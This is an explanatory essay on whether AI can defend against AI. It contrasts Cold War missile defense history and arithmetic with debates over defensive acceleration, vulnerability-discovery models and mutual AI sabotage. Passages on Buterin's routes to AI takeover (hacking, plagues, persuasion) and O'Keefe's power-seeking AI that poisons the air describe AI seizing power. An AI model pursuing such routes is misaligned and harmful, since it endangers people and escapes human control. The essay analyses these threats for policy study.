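# Can AI Defend Against AI? The Contrast with Nuclear Weapons

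## Why nuclear weapons left no effective defense

In security studies and AI policy, people who ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) can protect against the harms it makes possible often start by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. No country has found a way to shield its cities from a large nuclear attack. The United States and the Soviet Union became fairly stable rivals partly because neither could block the other's missiles, and both knew it. AI may be different, because a system that can break into a computer network can also find the network's flaws for its owners to repair. AI may also help make vaccines faster or monitor other AI systems. Some writers see these defensive uses as a way out of a dangerous period. Others expect attackers to keep the advantage, and still others argue that states' need for defensive AI will drive a race that no treaty can stop.

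All of them rely on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend or achieve to cancel a given amount of attacking effort. The Course Correct, an essay series on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, explains it with a hypothetical war. If invading half of a mountainous country costs three times as much as defending it, defense has the advantage. If the invader wants the whole country, the defender may have to spread a small population too thin, and the advantage can disappear. Whether a technology favors offense therefore depends on who the adversaries are and what the attacker wants, and this is true even of nuclear weapons.

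During the Cold War, each side could destroy the other and neither could prevent it, a condition strategists call mutual vulnerability. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 submarines with 656 missile launchers. Most of the submarines were at sea at any moment, where an enemy could not find them. A surprise attack would have been suicidal for the Soviet Union because it could not have destroyed all of these weapons.

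### The arithmetic of leakage

If an attacker launches 1,000 nuclear warheads and the defender stops 95% of them, the other 50 still explode, and each can wreck a city. To let only one through, the defender would have to stop 99.9%. A much lower interception rate could be enough against conventional bombers, because they had to return night after night and the repeated losses could wear out an air force.

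If each interception succeeds or fails independently, a 99.9% effective defense against 1,000 warheads misses one on average and has about a 63% chance of missing at least one. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the defense must be about 99.99% effective. Even a defense that stops most warheads can leave a national catastrophe. In 1967, McNamara put the number of American weapons on alert at more than 2,200 and judged that 400 of them would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. A Soviet defense that stopped four out of every five would have let 440 through.

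Engineers can try to reach such figures by layering defenses. Three layers that each stop 90% of the warheads reaching them let through one in 1,000, but only if the layers fail independently. If two layers rely on the same radars, an attacker can defeat both by blinding the radars. Safety engineers call it a common-mode failure when several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness.

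The attacker can also increase N. Doubling the number of warheads doubles the number that get through, and a defender who wants to hold that number at 50 must then stop 97.5% of the warheads instead of 95%. The attacker can get the same effect more cheaply by putting several warheads on one missile and sending each to a different target, so that the defender needs several interceptors to counter one launch. Missiles can also carry decoys. If 1,000 warheads travel among 9,000 decoys that the defender's radars cannot tell apart from them, a defender with 2,000 interceptors, enough for two shots at every warhead, can shoot at only a fifth of the objects. Even if every interceptor hits, about 800 warheads still arrive.

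### What happened to each improvement

American engineers met these problems one after another. In a top-secret paper of late 1966, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara reviewed this history while arguing about what to build next.

In 1959 the Army proposed to deploy Nike-Zeus, a system of 120 batteries with 50 interceptor missiles each, for $13 to $14 billion. The interceptor was slow, so crews had to fire it long before the incoming warhead reached the atmosphere. Above the atmosphere, a light decoy travels just as a heavy warhead does, and crews on the ground could not tell them apart. The plan called for firing three interceptors at each attacking missile, and the mechanically steered radars could track few targets at a time. President Eisenhower declined to put the system into production.

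Its successor, Nike-X, addressed both weaknesses. Radars that steered their beams electronically could track many more objects, and a new short-range interceptor called Sprint could climb 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so the defender could wait until the air had separated the simpler decoys from the warheads. But Sprint protected only an area about 25 miles in radius. An attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside that area and let the wind carry the fallout in. Because the defender had to place the interceptors in advance, an attacker could also concentrate its warheads on a few cities.

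So the designers added Spartan, a missile with a range of over 400 nautical miles. A dozen Spartan batteries could give the whole country some cover. But Spartan intercepted warheads in space, where decoys were again a problem. It also carried a nuclear warhead, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere create regions that block radar. An attacker could cause this "blackout" deliberately by setting off a few warheads early. McNamara admitted that nobody knew how many such explosions it would take to blind the American radars. He also pointed out that if the country had built Nike-Zeus in 1959, it would have had to replace most of the system almost before it worked.

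This history shows that the offense could respond to each advance in missile defense with something simpler, usually something already being designed, though it doesn't prove that missile defense must always fail. The United States, for example, had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on devices to help its missiles penetrate Soviet defenses.

### McNamara's case and Kosygin's objection

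McNamara opposed building Nike-X to protect cities from the Soviet Union even if it worked. His analysts estimated that without it, a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill about 100 million Americans. A lighter version costing about $10 billion would cut that to 15 million, and a heavier one costing nearly $20 billion would cut it to 10 million, if Moscow did nothing in response. McNamara called that assumption "most unrealistic". If the Soviet Union responded to the lighter system by adding 200 mobile missiles, deaths would rise back to 90 million. If it responded to the heavier one by adding 650, they would rise to 75 million.

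The prediction that Moscow would respond is the obvious weak point in McNamara's argument, but he had good evidence for it in how the United States had reacted to Soviet defenses. The Soviet Union was putting a missile defense around Moscow. Partly as a hedge against a larger one, the United States had already sped up the development of a new submarine missile and planned, with support from Congress, to build a new Minuteman that would carry three warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to deploy an American missile defense. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued that a full system might save 50 to 80 million American lives, according to Time's *The ABM*. McNamara's own figures are close to that if the Soviet Union does not respond, so much of the disagreement was about the Soviet reaction. Even after a Soviet buildup, the heavier system still saved 25 million people in his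 estimates, which is hard to dismiss as no meaningful reduction. He would presumably have replied that the estimates shifted a great deal with small changes in the attack, and that final costs would run 50 to 100% over.

The economic part of the argument used the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of stopping one more attacking weapon divided by the cost of adding that weapon. When the ratio is above 1, an attacker can offset added defenses for less than the defender spends on them. McNamara's analysts made a comparable estimate for whole forces, and their result depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten to deter an American attack.

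| American deaths needed to deter, in Soviet eyes (millions) | US spending on defense for each $1 of Soviet spending to offset it |
|---|---|
| 22 | $4.00 |
| 33 | $2.00 |
| 44 | $1.00 |
| 55 | $0.80 |
| 66 | $0.60 |

Whether offense was cheaper than missile defense depended on how many deaths the Soviet Union wanted to be able to threaten, though people often remember the debate as showing that offense is always cheaper. The Soviet Union could have undone the defense at a quarter of its cost if it was content to threaten 22 million deaths, but to threaten 66 million it would have had to outspend the United States. McNamara was persuaded by the argument that the Soviet Union had the means to restore its deterrent and would pay whatever that took.

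Soviet leaders did not accept the reasoning at first. Premier Alexei Kosygin told a London news conference in February 1967 that defensive systems did not cause arms races but were "a factor preventing the annihilation of people" (Anderson, 1967, *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*, *New York Times*). In June he met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara made the case against anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to him over lunch. A photograph caption from the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to the American record, compiled by Read in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin called McNamara's approach commercial and said he was shocked at the claim that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. He said that the trouble in the world came from offensive weapons and that he would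 discuss limits only if they covered both kinds. Johnson and McNamara answered that they had meant both all along. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the second day of talks records Kosygin objecting again that the American proposals seemed to concern only defensive systems.

The arithmetic of missile defense partly supports Kosygin, though he is easily portrayed as not yet having understood nuclear strategy. A defense that stops 95% of warheads is hopeless against 1,000, because 50 get through on average, but against ten the average is only half a warhead. Whether a defense is futile therefore depends on how many warheads it faces, and an agreement that limited defenses but let missiles multiply would have secured the advantage for the attacker.

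McNamara accepted the same point for small attackers. In September 1967 he publicly warned that if the United States deployed a heavy system, the Soviet Union would build enough missiles to "cancel out our defensive advantage." In the same speech, he announced a limited system to defend against China (transcript, U.S. Department of Defense, 1967). Wilson reported its $5 billion price in the *Washington Post* article *$5 Billion 'Thin' Plan Approved*. The 1966 memorandum had estimated that a light defense would cut American deaths from 5 million to none in an attack with 25 Chinese missiles, and from 10 million to 1 million in an attack with 75.

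Defending missile silos also looked better than defending cities. Against the worst Soviet threat that McNamara thought worth planning for, 90 Minuteman missiles would have survived a first strike in 1974 without a defense and 280 with one. A silo defense can let many warheads through and still work, because retaliation needs only some of the missiles. Unlike a city defense, it also doesn't reduce the other side's ability to retaliate.

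### The ABM Treaty and the Strategic Defense Initiative

By 1972 the Soviet government had come to accept limits on defenses. On May 26 of that year, Leonid Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow, along with an interim agreement on offensive missiles, which gave Kosygin at least part of the linkage he had asked for. The treaty let each country defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, neither site could protect the whole nation or become the basis for a system that did, so each country left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through. The treaty text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library limits the silo site to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol, published in the United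 Nations Treaty Series, cut the two areas to one.

The two governments intended the limit of 100 interceptors to leave each side without an effective defense. McNamara's analysts had expected the United States to have nearly 7,000 warheads on ballistic missiles by 1976, and 100 Soviet interceptors would have stopped fewer than 2% of them even if every one hit. Technology had already made both countries vulnerable, and the governments wrote that vulnerability into law when neither had a defense worth keeping.

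President Ronald Reagan reopened the question of defense in March 1983, when he called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative that followed researched layered defenses, some of them in space. Its most attractive idea was to hit a missile in the first minutes of flight, while its engines still burned, because one hit would destroy all its warheads and decoys before it could release them. But that required interceptors or lasers in orbit over the launch sites. An opponent could shoot at those, build missiles with a shorter burn, or launch so many missiles at once that too few defensive satellites would be overhead.

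In a February 1985 speech in Philadelphia, Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, named two tests that any such system would have to pass before the United States deployed it. The defense must be survivable, because an enemy that can knock it out has a reason to strike it first. It must also be cheaper at the margin, meaning that adding defense must cost less than adding the missiles to overcome it. In the terms used above, the cost-exchange ratio must fall below 1. Otherwise the opponent has an incentive to keep building missiles.

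Both problems had already appeared in the Nike-X papers. McNamara's analysts had noted that if the Soviet Union attacked the radars before the silos they protected, up to 90 fewer Minuteman missiles would survive. Nitze's tests added a way to judge an imperfect defense. A shield that lets some missiles through may still be worth having if the opponent cannot destroy it and cannot afford to overwhelm it. The United States never deployed the shield Reagan had described, and in 1993 the Clinton administration turned the program toward defense against shorter-range missiles.

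The ABM Treaty outlasted the Soviet Union by about a decade. On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* explains that the withdrawal clause required six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. In *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2002) cited terrorists and rogue states as his reason and spoke of defenses against limited attacks. McNamara had given a similar reason for the light system of 1967, and neither man claimed that missile defenses could stop a large arsenal.

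### Retaliation as a substitute for defense

Because of this history, people are often confused about which side nuclear weapons favor. Cities are open to attack, so offense seems to dominate. Theorists generally expect offense-dominant periods to be nervous and warlike, since whoever strikes first does best, but the great nuclear powers have not fought such a war.

In his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, is milder when defense has the advantage. Nuclear weapons give offense a decisive advantage in the damage it can do, because nobody can protect a city from them. Yet their effect on what a state can gain from attacking is close to that of strong defenses, since an attacker who can expect devastating retaliation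 has no more reason to start a war than one who can expect to be repelled at the border. Jervis concluded that deterrence had taken the place of defense, with much the same political effect.

Anyone who says that nuclear weapons are "offense-dominant" therefore has to say in which sense. The distinction also explains why McNamara could see missile defense as dangerous. When each side's safety depends on being able to retaliate, a system that protects one side's cities weakens the other side's ability to retaliate, and the other side will want to restore it.

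Deterrence can substitute for defense only under certain conditions. The retaliating side must have weapons that survive the first strike, it must know whom to retaliate against, and the attacker must have something to lose. The United States and the Soviet Union met all three conditions. All three might fail with a small group that released a pathogen or a hacker working through other people's computers, so a country that could not defend itself against such attackers might be unable to rely on the threat of retaliation. The stability of the Cold War depended greatly on who held the weapons, which is a reason for care in applying deterrence to technologies that many more people can use.

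### The claim about AI

The term "dual-use", meaning usable for both harmful and protective or civilian purposes, is too broad to distinguish AI from nuclear weapons. Writers who compare the two often apply it to both, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) groups AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology on this ground. Nuclear physics is dual-use because a reactor can supply a city with electricity, but a reactor can't stop an incoming warhead. The Spartan interceptor, which carried a nuclear explosive, is a poor counterexample. It gave the defender a weapon based on the same physics as the attacker's, but progress in warheads did not help the defender tell a warhead from a decoy, and detonating one could blind the defender's own radar.

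The nuclear comparison may fail for AI in other ways too. Mutual vulnerability worked because each side knew of it. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters carried by aircraft, and it expects no equivalent way to detect the arrival of a far more capable AI system. Rivals may not know how vulnerable they are, or whether the other side has just become less vulnerable.

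AI would differ from nuclear weapons if the same technology can be both the threat and the countermeasure, so that an advance in attack is also an advance in defense. This is a narrower claim than dual use. Software is the clearest example. Finding an unknown flaw in a program is the hard part of many attacks and also the first step in repairing it, and the same AI system can do it for either side. Nuclear weapons did not work this way, since a more accurate Soviet missile never made an American city easier to protect. But sharing a capability does not determine which side gains more from it. The attacker may need only one flaw while the defender has to repair all of them, which is the same leakage problem that defenses against nuclear missiles faced.

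## The case that AI can defend against AI

Leakage matters less if defenders can find nearly all of their own flaws before attackers do, or if an attack that gets through does little damage. People who expect AI to protect against AI hope for one or both of these. They disagree widely about how powerful AI will become and what else defense will require.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the view its best-known name, "d/acc", in his essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin thinks delaying technology does great harm, but he sees AI as different from other technologies and in need of unusual care. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*,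 later described the core idea as building technologies that shift the offense-defense balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power.

Vitalik Buterin's argument is partly political. Where attacking is easy, he expects either a constant risk of catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and then stays in charge. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, he contrasts island powers, which were safe enough to be open and democratic, with the Mongolian steppes, where people had to "conquer or be conquered". He also dislikes central control for the sake of safety, because the center can itself be the source of danger. And he doubts that governments can hold technology back for long, since whoever cheats gets ahead, though he counts nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far.

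Buterin applies this to AI by asking how an AI system would take over the world. It might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. Each route has its own defense, and building those defenses doesn't require assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Unlike deterrence, they also work against an unknown attacker, since a well-secured hospital network resists both criminals and rogue AIs. The argument is weaker if the list of routes is incomplete, which it may be.

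### Defending outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give similar advice, although they expect much less of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology that will spread gradually, as electricity did, and consider a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals speculative.

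They argue that developers cannot make a model safe against misuse by training it to refuse harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful depends on context the model doesn't have. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password may ask a model to collect public information about the employee and then write a persuasive email, but a marketing department might ask for the same things. The main defenses therefore have to be on the target's side, in email filters, browser protections and operating systems that block unauthorized access. Engineers developed all of these to stop human attackers and can strengthen them with AI.

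Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions could backfire. If developers train their models to refuse to look for software flaws, defenders lose a tool, while determined adversaries can train their own models. They argue that governments should instead build resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Examples include early warning systems, legal protections for researchers, and incentives for software developers to use AI in defense. They think limiting powerful AI to a few companies would reduce resilience. If most applications ran on the same few models, one weakness could expose them all. This is called a common-mode failure, and it happened in the 2000s when worms spread through Microsoft Windows.

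Google DeepMind gives defense a smaller role. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030. Their strategy against misuse is mainly to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors by securing the model against theft, training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and limiting who can use it. They also propose "societal readiness" mitigations, which use AI to harden society, for example by rapidly patching critical infrastructure. The aim is to prevent severe harm even if attackers obtain a dangerous capability.

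The developer puts its main effort into controlling access, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as brittle, but they and the developer would all use AI to repair weak systems. They can support these repairs without agreeing on how powerful AI will become, though that question affects whether repairs can replace access controls, because a much more capable attacker is more likely to find the flaws that repairs miss.

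### What the view depends on

The case for AI defense combines several claims, some of which could hold while others fail. The most basic is that finding a flaw to exploit takes the same skill as finding it to repair. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of odd inputs to other software until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but defenders adopted them as a standard tool, and the security industry paid for much of their development. This is good evidence about finding flaws, but fuzzers don't repair them. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) points to a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which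 AI systems both found and patched vulnerabilities automatically.

Defenders also own the systems under attack, so they can read source code and internal records that an outsider has to guess at, and they can test a program before releasing it. They get a further head start if a developer gives them a new model before everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan think evaluating models before release could help by giving defenders this time to prepare. But defenders can't always change the systems they own. A hospital may depend on a supplier to fix its scanners, and the supplier may have stopped supporting them.

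A third claim is that defenders outnumber and outspend attackers. This holds best for shared software. Everyone who uses a web browser has an interest in its security, and one fix by its developer can protect them all. The computers of a single school district don't benefit from this pooled effort, because nobody outside the district has much reason to pay for their security. Buterin would give owners of equipment more reason to pay by making them liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Nouri observes that AI companies still invest mostly in making general-purpose models more capable, and he wants public money for AI systems built specifically for defense.

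Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect jobs slowly because organizations take years to adopt new tools. The same reasoning creates a difficulty for AI defense, because schools, hospitals and water utilities would also be slow to adopt it. The two acknowledge that attackers can cause harm without going through this slow process, so they base their argument about misuse on the offense-defense balance rather than on slow adoption.

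### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

AI may give attackers and defenders the same improvement at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* why these improvements need not cancel out. Older definitions often express the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, and it should take $6 million to beat a defender who has spent $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe dropped that assumption and asked how the ratio changes as both sides spend more.

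Garfinkel and Dafoe began with a land invasion. A defender must spread its troops along a border because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker can concentrate on one point. When both armies are small, adding troops to both helps the attacker break through the defender's thin line. But a border has a limited length, and only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place. As the armies keep growing, the defender fills the whole line, and breaking through becomes harder because troops behind cover have an advantage over troops who must advance. A common rule of thumb says an attacker needs three times as many troops at the point of attack. France's Maginot Line illustrates the early part of this pattern. The fortifications did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the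 defense would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

The pattern called offensive-then-defensive scaling appears when a defender can hold any point it fully covers and can eventually cover every point, but an attacker can exploit gaps until then.

Missile defense probably does not follow it. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor hits its target with probability P, and each missile that gets through hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits on the ship is Q·A·(1−P)^(D/A). If there is one interceptor for each missile, interceptors work 90% of the time, and every missile that gets through hits, then ten missiles produce one hit on average and 1,000 produce 100. Adding equally to both sides therefore helps only the attacker. To reverse this,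 the defender would need enough interceptors to form a wall with no gaps, and they would probably get in each other's way long before that. The same arithmetic applies to nuclear warheads that get through a defense, though each one does much more damage.

Software may be different, because a program has a limited number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied zero days, which are flaws that attackers know about but the software's developers and users do not. When both sides search more, attackers at first gain more zero days, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. As the searching increases further, the defender finds so many that few are left for the attacker alone to find. In an article for War on the Rocks, they describe an end point where the defender has found every flaw there is to find.

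### A count of flaws

This simplified version of their model uses invented numbers. Suppose software has N independent flaws. An attacker finds a fraction a of them, and a defender finds and fixes a fraction d. A fraction 1−d of the flaws the attacker found are still open, so the attacker is left with N·a·(1−d) usable flaws.

| Share of 100 flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker keeps if the defender fixes all it finds | Flaws the attacker keeps if the defender fixes half of what it finds |
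|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | about 1 | about 50 |

If the defender repairs flaws instantly, the attacker does best when each side finds half of them. With 100 flaws, the attacker then finds 50, and the defender has already fixed 25 of those, which leaves 25 to exploit. If each side finds 10%, the attacker finds ten and the defender has fixed one of them, which leaves nine. If each side finds 90%, the attacker finds 90, but the defender has fixed 81 of them, which also leaves nine.

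The same formula gives the number of flaws an attacker must find to have, on average, one that the defender has not fixed. If the defender has fixed 50 of the 100 flaws, the attacker must find two. That rises to ten if the defender has fixed 90, and to all 100 if the defender has fixed 99. Each fix therefore adds little to the attacker's work until the defender has fixed nearly all the flaws, when each further fix adds a lot.

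But "near the end" is a demanding condition. When both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker still has about a 63% chance of keeping at least one, the same as the chance that at least one of 1,000 warheads gets through a 99.9% effective defense. To reduce that chance to 10%, both sides would have to find about 99.9%. The defender does better if the attacker needs more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, exploited four zero days in Windows. At 99%, an attacker who needed four would have them only about 2% of the time.

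These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, the number of flaws is finite and nobody adds new ones, but real developers add flaws whenever they write new code, and AI that writes code faster could add them faster. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect a decisive defensive advantage only if defenders find a large majority of their flaws and do so faster than new ones appear. Still, defenders mostly control how many flaws their software has, because attackers usually can't add flaws to someone else's program. Defenders never had this advantage against nuclear missiles, because an attacker facing missile defenses can build more warheads.

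Instant repair is probably the least realistic assumption. In the last column of the table, which leaves it out, the later defensive phase disappears. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, more searching by both sides never starts to help them. Even a finished fix does nothing until people install it, and this delay, known as patch lag, can be long.

The model also assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely find the flaws that defenders find, and that defensive searching therefore accomplishes little. A 2017 RAND study gave his argument some support, though not conclusive support. The top row of the table is consistent with it, since the defender's work there removes only one of the attacker's ten flaws. AI may increase the overlap if both sides use similar tools, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found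 that more overlap favors the defender. But if repairs are slow, more overlap could favor the attacker, whose tool would find flaws that the defender has found but not yet fixed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-run effect of automated discovery "ambiguous", which still seems right in theory. We can't tell from the formula where a given piece of software lies on the curve. An AI that moves both sides from 10% to 50% increases the risk, and the next one, which moves them from 50% to 90%, reverses that increase. A defender who survives the middle of the curve is better off continuing, because the risk is highest there.

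### Whether the balance has ever moved much

Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and technology, argued from history against expecting a large shift in the balance between attack and defense. He wrote that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, and that someone told back then that terrorists would carry powerful computers in their pockets would have predicted disaster. Yet hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude with no visible rise in biological attacks. His main evidence was a graph of the global rate of deaths in war from 1400 to 2013, which varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. He suggested that the balance stays stable because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs secure computers.

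Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that death rates don't measure the offense-defense balance. The balance applies to a particular pair of opponents, usually with respect to a particular territory. Strong defenses may reduce deaths by preventing wars, or increase them by prolonging wars, as in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better measure, and they suggest that the balance has been less stable. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, whereas 100,000 years ago the four most powerful groups surely held less than 1%.

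A stable average also doesn't protect every society. O'Keefe points out that states have used temporary advantages to conquer or wipe out others. An AI system trying to seize power would need only one such advantage. It might also escape the constraint Tabarrok relied on, because it could use weapons that don't threaten it. O'Keefe's deliberately crude example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable. Humans would have to spend enormous sums to survive, while an AI that no longer needed human labor would have little to defend.

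O'Keefe's remaining objection is that the deadliest wars have become deadlier, even though the average rate has not risen. This is weaker than it looks, since the increase may come from more countries fighting at the same time rather than from each war doing more damage to the countries in it. One commenter on O'Keefe's post noted that the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population but barely affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the world at once.

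The cybersecurity record has a different problem, which is that people adapt to the danger. Banks and shops moved online because they thought they could protect themselves there. If attacks had been easier, there would be less of value on the internet, and the losses might look just as tolerable. Encryption shows that the balance between attack and defense can move a long way. During the Second World War, teams of experts broke Germany's Enigma cipher. Today anyone can download free software whose encryption no government is known to be able to break. This shift counts against Tabarrok's claim of stability, but because it favored defenders, it supports the hope behind defensive acceleration.

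His evidence is best taken as a reason not to assume that every powerful new technology favors attackers. It provides little information about whether AI will favor them, and almost none about how bad a temporary advantage could be.

### What a defense-based exit would look like

In a defense-based exit, a period of danger ends because attacks fail or no longer benefit the attacker, without anyone giving up weapons or fearing retaliation. Buterin imagines one in 2042, when a new virus appears that could have been five times worse than Covid. Buildings already filter their air, people's pocket testers get an update that detects the virus, and instructions for making a vaccine will be ready within weeks. About 60% of people follow advice to wear a mask or stay home when a test is positive, and the outbreak is over within two months.

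The scene also shows that leakage is more serious for some threats than for others. The defenses let many infections through, but the outbreak still shrinks because each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. A city has no comparable way to recover if its defenses let through one nuclear warhead in 20.

The equivalent for computers would be less visible. Developers would use AI to find most flaws before releasing software, and updates would reach hospitals and power stations quickly. Nouri imagines defensive AI as a "digital immune system" that learns the normal activity of a system such as a power grid and stops unusual commands before they damage equipment. He expects attackers to keep adapting, as pathogens do, so a defense-based exit would need permanent upkeep, and a government that stopped paying for it could fall back into danger.

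People who hold this view still acknowledge serious problems. Narayanan is optimistic about catastrophic risks, and says in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, that "we have work to do but we're on track". But he and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition. They recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defense for a time, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk now. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it important, but insufficient, to have efforts such as Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give selected defenders early use of a powerful model.

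Buterin, the best-known advocate of accelerating defense, also concedes the most. The criticism he found most compelling was that defenses might take decades to build, while superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might arrive in about six years. He responded with two ways to slow AI development. He would make people who use, offer or develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would give the world the ability to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week, and the approval would cover all of the chips or none. He calls both measures "temporary stopgaps" because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

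Narayanan and Kapoor would not build such a brake, but they admit that part of their program could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want competition between developers and wide access to AI for defense, including open-weight models, which anyone can run or alter because their developers publish the parameters. They advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. However, a government that changes course can't recall models that people have already downloaded.

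## The case that attackers keep the advantage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that AI often favors offense. Their main examples are biology and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. They would rather stop dangerous models from spreading than try to recall them later.

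Pathogens and attacks on power and water systems would be hard to defend against. Someone who releases a pathogen has to make it only once, because it then copies itself. Defenders have to detect it, design a treatment and get the treatment to millions of people. Operators of power and water systems often run old equipment that they can't easily switch off to update, so a flaw that AI helps an attacker find may stay open for years. Attackers keep an advantage even when both sides have the same AI, because much of the defender's slow work happens away from the computer.

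The three also cite the failure of missile defense, including the Strategic Defense Initiative. The comparison fits biology better than software. Someone who designs pathogens can keep making new ones, much as the Soviet Union could keep adding warheads, but an attacker usually can't add flaws to someone else's program. Infrastructure is hard to defend mostly because repairs are slow, a problem missile defense didn't really have.

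### Restricted access and threatened sabotage

If defenses can't be trusted, attacks have to be stopped earlier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to restrict access to dangerous AI to prevent attacks by terrorists and other small groups. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they call for monitoring and stronger export controls on AI chips.

They expect states to deter one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Suppose China came close to building an AI that could improve itself repeatedly and give its owner a growing lead in both weapons and defenses. The United States might threaten to stop the project. It could secretly corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, or physically damage the data centers. China and Russia would make the same threat against an American project.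 If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to try for a monopoly. The three write in TIME that a credible threat of offense "is likely the best defense."

MAIM is a kind of mutual vulnerability in which each side can wreck the other's AI projects, rather than its cities. It is harder for a government to carry out than nuclear deterrence, because a state has to act before its rival has done any harm, based on a guess about what the rival's project will become. A nuclear power retaliates after it has seen an attack.

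In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such threats would deter anyone. They list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and judge that MAIM lacks four and may lack the other three. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. A rival may hide a data center underground or spread a training run over many sites. Even a government that can see the data center may misjudge what the AI inside it can do. Sabotage might also only delay the project, since the owner can rebuild or move the work elsewhere.

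Their most serious objection is that the threats may not be credible. They note that the United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that sabotaged an American project would therefore risk nuclear war to prevent a danger it couldn't be sure of. China might be able to steal the American model instead, or its nuclear forces might still deter an American attack even if the United States had far better AI. If American leaders think China would accept that danger rather than sabotage the project, they have little reason to stop it.

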